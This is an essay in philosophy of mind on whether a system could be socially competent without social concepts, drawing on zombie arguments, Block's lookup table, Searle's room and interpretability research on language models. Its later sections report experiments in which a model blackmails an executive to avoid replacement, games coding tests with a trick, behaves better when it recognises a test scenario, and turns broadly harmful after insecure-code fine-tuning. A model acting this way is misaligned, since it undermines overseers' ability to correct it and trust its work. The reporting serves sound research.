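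In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) attacks the first premise. He argues that people who claim to conceive of zombies underestimate the task and imagine something that doesn't fit the definition. Zombies by definition behave exactly as we do, so they must be as likely as we were to develop words for mental states. The philosophers Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger, for instance, thought this extremely implausible. Zombies must also complain about pain and wonder why it has to hurt. Dennett calls a zombie that can reflect on its own states in this way a "zimbo". He suspects that people who think zombies are obviously different from us are picturing something simpler, such as a moth that mates when it detects the right chemical, without having sexual fantasies.

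Dennett also compares consciousness to health. Suppose someone claimed that an unhealthy body could in principle do everything a healthy one can, including pole vaulting and swimming the English Channel, and then asked what health was for. They would be treating health as an extra part that we could remove without changing what the body can do. Dennett thinks consciousness is likewise a large collection of capacities, so we can't remove it and keep the capacities.

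This comparison will persuade only those who already think consciousness consists of capacities, which believers in zombies deny. But Dennett's warning about imagination does not depend on his theory, so anyone who claims to conceive of a zombie can check whether they have pictured something too simple.

In 2020, about 1,600 academic philosophers gave their views on zombies. Around 16 per cent thought them inconceivable, 37 per cent conceivable but not possible, and 24 per cent possible. The rest gave some other answer. About three in five therefore think zombies are at least conceivable, and comparing a system without social concepts to a zombie would not convince them that the system is incoherent. Anyone who thinks it is incoherent has to show that it has a problem zombies don't have.

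### Apologies, agreements and lies

The parallel argument about social concepts is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author. It starts with a hypothetical duplicate that apologises, negotiates and detects lies as well as a person does, but has no concept of an apology, an agreement or a lie. If this duplicate is conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then a being can be socially competent without having social concepts. The logical reading of "cannot coherently lack" implies that the duplicate is inconceivable in the strict sense that reasoning alone can rule it out.

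Dennett's warning applies here too, because it is easy to picture something much simpler than the duplicate, such as a program with a stock of polite phrases. Suppose the user writes to his sister that he is sorry she was upset, and she replies that this is not an apology. The duplicate has to recognise that she has a point, since he expressed regret that she was upset without admitting that he did anything wrong. If two people agree on the price of a flat and then discover that only one of them thought it included the piano, the duplicate has to work out what, if anything, they agreed. It has to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, an actor's lines, and a true statement meant to mislead. When someone objects to one of its answers, it has to know whether the objection is right.

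Anyone who believes in the duplicate faces a dilemma. If it handles every new case as well as a competent person, it seems to lack nothing. If it fails in some cases, it is not a duplicate, and we can find its failures.

A believer could say that the duplicate lacks the right inner workings, or the right history and surroundings. The most serious objections to the dilemma rely on answers of this kind. Two other answers are weaker. If the believer says that the duplicate lacks experience, then it is much like an ordinary zombie, and we would need a further argument that having a concept requires experience. If the believer says that the duplicate doesn't care whether it keeps its promises, the same is true of a con artist, who still has the concept of a promise.

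Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, use the other half of the dilemma to defend a thought experiment about Z, a chatbot that excels at every possible language test. They argue that Z can't be relying on spurious correlations, as the email filter did when it looked for the words "I promise". Some messages won't fit a spurious correlation, and Z would fail on those, but the thought experiment assumes that Z never fails where people succeed.

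In real systems, though, failures can exist without anyone finding them. Suppose an assistant mishandles one apology in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 cases at random has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure at all. If a million people each ask it for help with one apology, it will mishandle about a hundred. The failures might also occur mainly in cases nobody checks, such as lies that the victim never discovers. The dilemma is therefore more useful for clarifying what we are imagining than for reassuring an auditor.

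### Is the duplicate harder to conceive than the zombie?

The main difference between the two cases is that people often think of experience as something beyond function, but many think that having a concept is largely a matter of function. Many philosophers would say that a list of everything pain does, such as making people wince, limp and complain, leaves out how pain feels. In a 2020 survey, 62 per cent of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered the question thought there was a "hard problem" of consciousness, roughly the problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience. But if we described everything someone can do with the concept of an apology, including recognising a bad one and explaining what is wrong with it, it would be much less natural to think we had left out the concept.

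Philosophers' views about what makes a thought be about something also differ from their views about consciousness. Only around 13 per cent of the 700 or so who answered that question chose experience. The most popular answer, at 35 per cent, was causes or something like natural purposes. This answer counts against the zombie comparison, but it doesn't imply that behaviour is enough. On this view, a duplicate that came together by accident yesterday might lack the concept of a promise because it had never had any contact with people who make promises. An AI trained on human writing does have a causal connection to people's promises, so its history would be a poor reason to deny that it has the concept.

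Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, draws on Wittgenstein to argue against hidden extras of any kind. Words have meaning only if other people can check how we use them. If a word stood for something purely private, that thing could be absent and nothing in our language would change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to beg the question against believers in zombies, who think we do talk about private experience. But the objection has much less force for social concepts. People constantly judge in public whether someone understands what an apology is, from what he says and does. They may wonder whether he meant a particular apology, but that is a question about his sincerity rather than his understanding.

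These differences make the duplicate harder to conceive than the zombie. Dennett's comparison with health also suits the duplicate better than the zombie, because understanding apologies looks like a collection of abilities. But the duplicate is easier to conceive in another way, because it only has to match a person's social competence and we can imagine almost anything inside it, while a zombie has to share all of a person's physical properties. Many physicalists accept that a system could behave like a person, or even be organised like one, without having experiences, and deny only that a complete physical copy could lack them.

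If a zombie does everything you do without having experiences, then experience seems to make no difference to what anyone does. The duplicate doesn't have the same awkward consequence for concepts, because your concept of a promise may explain why you keep your word while something else explains the duplicate's behaviour, just as petrol moves a car and muscles move a horse.

How conceivable the duplicate is therefore depends on how much it has in common with a person.

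| What the system shares with a person | Could it lack experience? | Could it lack the concept of an apology? |
|---|---|---|
| All physical properties, history and surroundings | Most philosophers find this conceivable, but fewer think it possible | Very hard to conceive |
| The way its internal states work together, but not what it is made of | Many physicalists allow this | Hard to conceive, unless concepts require experience or the right history |
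| Behaviour only | Easier to conceive than a zombie | Conceivable, if inner workings matter |

A duplicate that resembles us internally is harder to conceive than a philosophical zombie, but one that resembles us only in behaviour may be easier to conceive. The most important objections to the dilemma involve systems of this second kind.

### Block's lookup table

People are easily fooled by conversation. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. The program does not undermine the dilemma, because it rarely fools anyone who deliberately explores what it can do.

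In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block wanted an example that would not fail in this way. He defends "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could do all the same things, and would have done the same things in any other circumstances, yet only one of them might be intelligent. By "intelligent" Block means, roughly, having any thought or reason at all.

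Block's example is an imaginary machine that looks up its side of a conversation in a table. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes how it works. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The table stores every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and continues in the same way. The table also has to store a delay for each reply, because a person would take longer over a long division than over a greeting. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it shows is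 its programmers'.

A table of this kind could contain a good reply to everything the user's sister might say about Saturday's dinner. If she wrote "But you promised", the machine would find that line and send an apology. If she asked why a promise matters, it would find a good explanation. But nothing in the machine connects one apology with another, because each is only a string of characters stored after other strings.

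If Block is right about the machine, then the duplicate is conceivable, at least for an hour, and the logical reading is false. A defender of that reading would have to say that the right behaviour is enough for having a concept, whatever produces it. Few people would say this about the lookup table, and McDermott reports that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it.

Programmers can replace a calculation with a stored list of its results, and McDermott suggests that Block's table could likewise be an optimised version of a program that models a human mind, produced by automatic rules. On this view, we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. This is a good reason not to assume that a table must have a trivial origin, but it is less convincing as a claim about concepts, since a printed multiplication table does not multiply, even though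 it may come from a calculator. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine does not behave like an intelligent person and is not a duplicate of one.

A more practical reply is that the table would be too large to store. Suppose the sister has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn and has time for 40 turns in an hour. The table would then need 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table would also have to cover silly remarks, and one for a lifetime of social dealings would be far larger. McDermott adds that the argument works only if the time limit is fixed in advance and the judges cannot compare notes and notice that the same table produced all their conversations.

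Designers could shrink the table by storing one reply for many different wordings of the same complaint. But the machine would then have begun to classify what people say, as Dennett's Martians would if they saw the pattern in orders for shares. McDermott mentions Dowe and Hajek's proposal to require any program taking the Turing test to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. Such a program could not treat each apology as a separate case. The lookup table is therefore a strong objection to the logical reading but not to the resource reading, which concerns systems with limited memory.

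Goldstein and Stanovsky also reply that a machine that relies on memory must fail somewhere, because people can produce infinitely many meaningful texts and a machine can store only finitely many. This is true, but the first failure might come with a text longer than anyone could read in a lifetime. The size of the table is a better reason to think that no such machine will ever exist.

### Searle's Chinese room

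In Searle's story, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives messages in Chinese. He follows a rule book for manipulating the symbols and sends out replies that would satisfy a Chinese speaker. The rule book need not be nearly as large as Block's table. The man understands none of the messages, and Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. Of about 1,000 philosophers who gave their views on the case in 2020, 67 per cent said there was no understanding and 18 per cent said there was. This makes it harder to claim that philosophers treat understanding as a matter of function alone.

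A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system. He does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese, but the whole system might. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

Suppose the rules describe a language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, and that producing each word takes one multiplication per number. A man who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would need over 3,000 years to produce a single word. Memorising the numbers at the same rate would take just as long. When we imagine him answering questions about dinner, we are picturing a much smaller set of rules, which could not give the answers. Dennett accuses believers in zombies of the same mistake. Our first reaction to the story is therefore poor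 evidence that a system following the full set of rules wouldn't understand Chinese, though this doesn't prove that it would.

It is also unclear what Searle thinks is missing. Goldstein and Stanovsky quote him as writing in 2010 that a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality is the property of being about something). If consciousness is missing, the room is like a zombie, and it lacks the concept of an apology only if having that concept requires consciousness. If intentionality is missing, the room's messages are about apologies only in the sense that readers take them to be.

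Suppose the room sends the sister an apology in Chinese and later warns the user not to give her the same excuse twice. It is hard to see what these messages could be about other than the apology and the excuse. On Searle's own theory of society, the first message can count as an apology because people accept it as one. A defender of Searle can fairly answer that their acceptance gives the message a social status but doesn't give the room any understanding. Many people would say the same of a birthday card with a printed apology. But unlike the card, the room can use what it has said to deal with new cases, which is much of what we expect from someone who understands apologies.

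### An alien route to the right behaviour

A system might also be general and efficient but produce the right behaviour in a way quite unlike ours. Shanahan thinks language models are already like this to some extent. Their behaviour is very human-like, but he calls what goes on underneath "radically exotic". He describes a model as playing a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. A user can return to an earlier point and get a different continuation, so the same assistant might offer the sister a frank apology in one version and an excuse in another.

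Block gives a good reason to think that minds can differ in such ways without lacking anything. He imagines Martians who behave just like humans. We trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours, as if their designers had made different engineering choices. For example, one design might reason directly with English sentences, while another first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logic clearer. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to say that the Martians are not intelligent because of such differences.

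One important difference between the Martian and the lookup table is whether the system treats different apologies as having something in common. If apologies in many different wordings activate the same internal state, and that state affects the system's predictions, advice and other responses, then on most functional accounts the system has a concept of an apology, however strange the state would look to us.

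The hard case is a system with no such state. It might instead combine thousands of categories that have no English names and that group cases in ways that seem pointless to us. Limits on memory and speed rule out the lookup table and the predictor that works from physics alone, but they don't obviously rule out this system.

The need to talk to people limits how alien the system could be. When the sister asks whether her brother's message was an apology, a full duplicate has to answer within a few seconds, and it has to manage this in new cases too. It must therefore contain some procedure for getting from its own categories to our word. That procedure amounts to a translation of our concept, even if it is too long and tangled for an auditor to follow. We could say the system has a very awkward concept of an apology, though someone who thinks a concept has to be a single, reusable part of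 a mind would say it has no such concept. This system is the most realistic version of the duplicate, because it needs neither an impossible memory nor impossible speed.

### Chatbot Z and moral zombies

Two published thought experiments resemble the concept-lacking duplicate, but they remove something other than concepts. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, chatbot Z is supposed to lack experience. Readers can inspect its code, its training data and everything else about it, and then have to say whether it understands. Goldstein and Stanovsky think that people who say yes mean "functional understanding", which is performing a task at least as well as a human expert. By this definition, modern chess engines understand chess. People who say no mean "conscious understanding", which requires the same performance plus experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky do not say which definition is right, but they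 think much of the dispute about language models comes from confusing the two.

Their choice leaves out Block's view that a system might fail to understand because of how it works, whether or not it has experience. They discuss this possibility but think Z's perfect performance rules out the worrying mechanisms, such as spurious correlations and memorised answers. But perfect performance doesn't rule out a system that combines thousands of unfamiliar categories. The question about the duplicate is also narrower, because someone could agree that Z has no experience and still think it has the concept of a promise.

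*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) describes creatures that act just like moral agents but feel nothing. They give to charity and protect the vulnerable, or they betray and threaten people, without guilt or sympathy. Véliz thinks we can conceive of such creatures, but not as moral agents. If you ask a moral zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, it may move, but she doubts it moves for the reason you gave, since it has never felt pain. She argues that a being that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

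Véliz concludes that something important is missing even when behaviour is as good as ours, whereas the dilemma suggests that nothing is. These conclusions can both be true because she is mainly asking what it takes to be a responsible moral agent, which is more than knowing what a promise is. She cites psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to talk about moral arguments but lack guilt and sympathy.

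Véliz also doubts that algorithms will ever match human moral behaviour, because they follow proxies for moral reasons. For example, a rule against making people cry usually works, but it would stop an algorithm from vaccinating a child. Adding an exception for vaccinations would not be enough, just as a rule about illness was not enough for the restaurant's booking software. If she is right, these algorithms fail in some cases and so are not duplicates. The argument is strongest against rules that programmers write by hand, but a trained system could also learn a proxy. She also worries that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who design and use them avoid blame. That is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it isn't evidence about what the algorithms understand.

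Véliz's claim about pain does threaten part of the dilemma. The user asked the assistant not to hurt his sister. If understanding "hurt" requires having felt some kind of pain, a system without feelings could handle every conversation about hurt perfectly and still not fully understand the word. Véliz requires some experience of pleasure and pain, though not exactly the same experience, since she thinks someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. For "hurt", and perhaps for "blame" if blaming someone involves resentment, the duplicate may be about as conceivable as a zombie. It is much harder to see what feeling a system would need to understand that the sister can release her brother from his promise.

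## What tests and internal measurements of language models show

Real language models sometimes fail where a competent person succeeds, whereas the thought experiment stipulates that the concept-lacking duplicate never does. Researchers can count and classify these failures, and can sometimes look inside a model to find out how it reached its answer. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the studies below, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

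### Predicting what people find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on unwritten rules. They paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus, flirting at a job interview and doing a jigsaw puzzle in church. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of every scenario.

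GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the participants' average ratings by 0.68 points on average, and none of the 555 participants came closer. The estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer to the average than at least 96 per cent of participants, even when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings participants could give.

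The comparison with individuals favours the models, because the participants were giving their own ratings rather than guessing the average. Suppose half of them rate kissing at the cinema 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so everyone is two points off, even if they all know that opinion is evenly divided. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting what she takes the shared standard to be. This is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so where people know that they disagree. The 89 per cent figure is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the comparison with individuals.

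GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while the participants' average was 6.43. The model may have assumed that the person was reading a novel, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture. It also rated mumbling at the cinema far too low, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk there. The models tended to err in the same direction. Strimling and colleagues suspect that some social understanding requires more than patterns in text.

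Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room almost five points too low, but the three other models were within about one point. GPT-5 rated reading in church slightly too high. Shared errors could also come from similar training data, or from phrases that people and models understood differently.

The study is strong evidence that models track American norms. It is also some evidence of mastery, because a model has to extend what it knows to cases few people have written about, such as jigsaw puzzles at job interviews. But the models had to answer with a number and no justification, so the study did not test whether they could explain a norm or draw inferences from it. It also gives no evidence of commitment, because a system can predict that people disapprove of cursing in church without following that norm itself.

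### What someone else believes

Psychologists call the ability to keep track of other people's mental states "theory of mind". They usually test it by asking about someone's false belief. For example, a woman finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the person taking the test has to say what she thinks is in it. The right answer is chocolate, but to give it, the test-taker has to set aside their own knowledge that the bag contains popcorn. Children learn to do this between the ages of about four and six.

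Recent work focuses more on whether models use what they know about beliefs. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) points out that a model normally reads the whole story, so a correct answer may not show that it distinguished its own knowledge from a character's. The researchers therefore had the model work out what a speaker with a false belief meant, and then choose what to do. Suppose the user has moved the good glasses to the sideboard without telling his sister, and she asks him to fetch "the glasses in the cupboard", where only chipped ones are left. Someone who attends only to her words will bring the chipped glasses instead of the good ones she wants.

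GPT-4 often chose an action without properly taking the speaker's words and beliefs into account. Because GPT-4 dates from 2023, this is weak evidence about the best current models. But *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) also reports that models can be good at answering questions about mental states without being good at acting on the answers, and that many open models still fail when researchers make trivial changes to a task.

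The practice of making trivial changes to tasks began with a dispute in 2023. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman responded by slightly altering such tasks. In one altered version, the bag is transparent, so the woman can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but failed the altered versions. In a broad comparison in 2024, GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony and other non-literal speech.

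Ullman's alteration is a good test because a system that always answers with the label is right whenever the bag is opaque and wrong whenever it is transparent. Testers now often include stories in which the character's belief is true. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses these stories as a baseline to distinguish a model that doesn't understand beliefs from one that didn't follow the story.

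The tests have also become broader. *CogToM* (2026) covers misunderstandings, beliefs about other people's beliefs, and seven tasks on non-literal speech. An assistant would need to understand all of these to respond well when the sister writes "Do what you like". *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether a model can plan and carry out actions that lead someone to form a belief. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) judges models by their behaviour and reports specific weaknesses in how they model their own mental states.

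GPT-3.5's mistakes on altered tasks were worse than an occasional slip, which would not show that an adult lacks the concept of a belief. The model failed to account for what people could see, and seeing something is one of the main ways to come to believe it. A system that fails in this way may track beliefs in familiar stories, but it hasn't mastered the concept. Success on altered tasks is less informative than it was in 2023, because Ullman's examples have been public for years and developers may have trained newer models on them. The best evidence of mastery would come from new tasks that require the model to act on someone's belief, and models have done less well on those.

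### Finding a concept inside a network

A model that relies on a trick can give the same answer as one that represents what the woman believes, so researchers also look inside the model. Its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space.

Researchers can find the direction for anger by giving the model many passages about angry people and many about people who are not angry. They average the internal states for each group and subtract the not-angry average from the angry one to get a direction *v*. For a new internal state *h*, they can calculate how far it points along *v*. A tool that detects a concept in this way is called a probe. Researchers can also train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break each internal state down into a few active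 features from a very large set. They usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

A probe can give misleading results even when it does well on test dialogues. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same types, it was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

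Even a probe that detects the right thing shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the model's internal state along the probe's direction and see how the output changes. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction *v* to the internal state *h*, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α controls the strength. Or they can remove the direction, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* if *v* has length one. If adding a direction for anger makes the model write angrily, and changes of the same size in random directions don't, then the anger direction has a causal effect on what the model writes.

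A strong push along a direction may also put the model into a state it would never enter by itself, so the direction may affect behaviour in the experiment even if it normally doesn't. Removing the direction is a better test of what the model normally relies on. The label "anger" is still the researchers' interpretation, and they have to check it against cases they didn't use to find the direction.

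### Emotions and other people's beliefs

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, and used them to find a direction for each emotion. They then checked that the directions responded to meaning as well as wording. In one test, a cheerful user says he has taken some Tylenol, his pain is gone, and he would like more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, with the rest of the message unchanged, made the "terrified" direction more active in the later layers.

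The direction for "guilty" is closest to a core social concept. It makes the model more likely to produce words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". The directions also matched situations that did not name the emotion, including one in which a user forgot his mother's birthday and she found out he had been at a party.

The researchers then steered the model in two difficult situations. In the first, a variant of the blackmail experiment that Mumford cites, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 could threaten to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. In the second, the model was asked to write code that added up lists of numbers faster than was possible. It could pass the tests only with a trick that would give wrong answers on other lists.

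| Change to the model's internal state | Blackmailed the executive | Used the trick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less common, so the effects did not depend simply on whether an emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Adding very strong anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. When the researchers added "desperate" in the coding task, the model used the trick every time, but its text showed no clear sign of desperation.

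The same direction also changes what the assistant does, which would be surprising if the model represented desperation only as a topic in stories. The assistant behaves roughly as a desperate person might, and this is good evidence that a human-like concept affects its conduct. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything, so Véliz's question of whether understanding "hurt" requires having felt pain remains open. The result is also not evidence of commitment, because being moved by desperation is different from being guided by a norm.

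The model also distinguishes between people, with one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. It uses the same two sets whether the speakers are a user and an assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2". Attributing different states to different individuals is part of having the concept of an agent. However, the researchers found no direction that continuously tracks one character's emotion. The model seems to retrieve that emotion when the text mentions the character again.

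Sofroniew and colleagues describe similar results on beliefs. Zhu and colleagues could read from a model's internal state whether a belief was true or false from a character's point of view. Altering these representations changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks. This is evidence that at least some correct answers depend on a representation of what people believe, rather than on a trick like always reading the label. Other researchers found that models represent the user's age, gender and social position, and that changing these representations changes how the models respond.

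Researchers can find directions for character traits in much the same way, and call them persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in models that have only been through pre-training. The researchers give the model a description of a man called Alex, who either wants to make others suffer or has a strong ethical compass. The model then continues a text about what Alex would do in some situation, and the researchers compare its internal states between the two versions. These models have had no training as assistants yet, so any representation of an evil character must come from text, most of it written by people.

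### How bad behaviour spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers even to questions unrelated to code. This unexpected result, which researchers call emergent misalignment, led to experiments on character traits.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) highlights a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material for a security course. Models trained on this version mostly stayed well behaved. The code was nearly identical in both versions, so the models must have been responding to what the training examples implied about the writer's intentions.

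The leading explanation is that a model learns about many kinds of character in pre-training, including villains. Fine-tuning could then make insecure code more likely by activating the model's representation of a villain, rather than by teaching it a narrow rule about code. This may take only a small change because the representation already exists. The model uses the same representation when it gives medical or financial advice, so the change affects that advice too.

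*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the features this explanation predicts. Turning one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, up or down was especially effective at making models behave worse or better. Some reasoning models wrote in their chain of thought that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested the explanation more directly. The researchers found a small set of directions, present before any fine-tuning, that bad training data from four unrelated fields had in common. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data led to a broad misalignment rate of 27.7 per cent, but the rate fell to zero when they removed these directions from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning. Adding the directions to a model with no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. A fixed amount of bad data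 also did more harm when it was spread over more fields. Similarly, someone who cheats at work, at cards and on his taxes seems more dishonest to people than someone who cheats just as often but only at cards.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models misaligned up to 62 per cent of the time, and the researchers could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

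But fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make models misbehave, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same content did. One explanation is that a model learns what villains are like when it predicts stories about them, but learns to behave like a villain when it practises giving a villain's answers.

These results support the view that models have a general representation of bad characters, which covers many fields, depends on intentions, and strongly affects behaviour. It is less clear whether this representation amounts to our concept of a bad person. Vetter and colleagues found that bad training strengthened features for sarcasm as well as for deception and manipulation, but most people don't think sarcasm makes someone wicked. The models may have learned the stock villain of popular fiction. To show mastery of the concept, a model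 would also have to judge correctly a polite fraudster, or a kind man who lies to protect a friend from an attacker.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found another reason for doubt. They fine-tuned the same open model on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others also behaved harmfully but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A simpler explanation than a dishonest character claiming to be good is that fine-tuning changed how these latter models behaved without changing how they described themselves, and so did not give them one consistent character.

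The experiments also show that a model's conduct depends little on which concepts it has. Developers can reverse emergent misalignment with a small amount of harmless training data, even data unrelated to ethics. There is no reason to think the model loses the concept of a villain when it stops acting like one. A model can therefore represent bad conduct well without reliably avoiding it.

### Concepts a model could put into words

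In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a larger study of the concepts a model uses when it reasons, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the model's internal state that makes the model more likely to output that token, either immediately or later. The researchers measure how small changes to the internal state affect the model's output, and average the results over 1,000 texts. They average because they want to know what the model is generally ready to output, not just what it is about to output in one text.

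The lens can reveal steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, a swap produced the predicted new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

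Another experiment is relevant to the idea that a concept must be a single, reusable part of a mind. In several questions about France, researchers replaced the model's internal representation of France with that of China, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Several different inferences therefore relied on the same representation, roughly as we would expect on an inferential account of concepts. But across 16 types of question, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The questions were about countries, months, animals and numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that promises and permissions work in the same way.

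The study includes some social concepts, mostly in individual cases. In the blackmail test, "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional" were among the words that appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. The finished version of Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When the researchers removed directions for words like "fake" and "test scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13. In most of the others it still refused and gave ethical reasons. Recognising the test was therefore only part of the reason it behaved well.

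Another experiment bears on commitment. The researchers interrupted transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work with a question, such as what the most honest course would be. They trained the model to answer by reflecting on ethical principles, but didn't train it on the work itself. Afterwards it behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens while it worked. Removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement. This is some of the best evidence that a representation of a norm can guide what a model does. It doesn't fully show commitment, because someone committed to honesty also criticises dishonesty in others and accepts criticism for her own.

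The directions the lens finds never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal state, but they seem to be important for reasoning through a hidden step. When the researchers suppressed the most active directions, the model could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical and whether a review was favourable. However, its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero under the strongest suppression.

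This is evidence against the view that nothing inside a language model would translate well into human thinking, which Yudkowsky in 2022 thought was very likely true of GPT-3. In these later models, much of the reasoning uses representations that correspond to ordinary words. But the method can't rule out alien concepts. It starts from a vocabulary that people use, so it would miss a concept with no name, or show it only as an odd mixture of words. It also doesn't show a concept's boundaries. If "hurt" appeared in the lens while the assistant was writing to the sister, the user still wouldn't know whether the model's concept covered a lie that she never discovers.

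The title refers to a theory that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available for speech and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and some of their queries led Anthropic to add to the study. *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. For questions about concepts, it matters more that the same representations are available for several uses.

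### Unnamed features and unreliable explanations

At least 90 per cent of the variation lies outside what the lens can read, but much of this may be routine processing rather than alien thinking. Gurnee and colleagues compared their directions with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, and most features did not line up with any word. Those that didn't were mainly low-level ones, for things like grammar and bookkeeping. A feature that tracks punctuation, for example, has no everyday name, but it does not replace a social concept such as a promise. Still, researchers find it easiest to describe features that resemble something they know, so some of the others may be stranger than they look.

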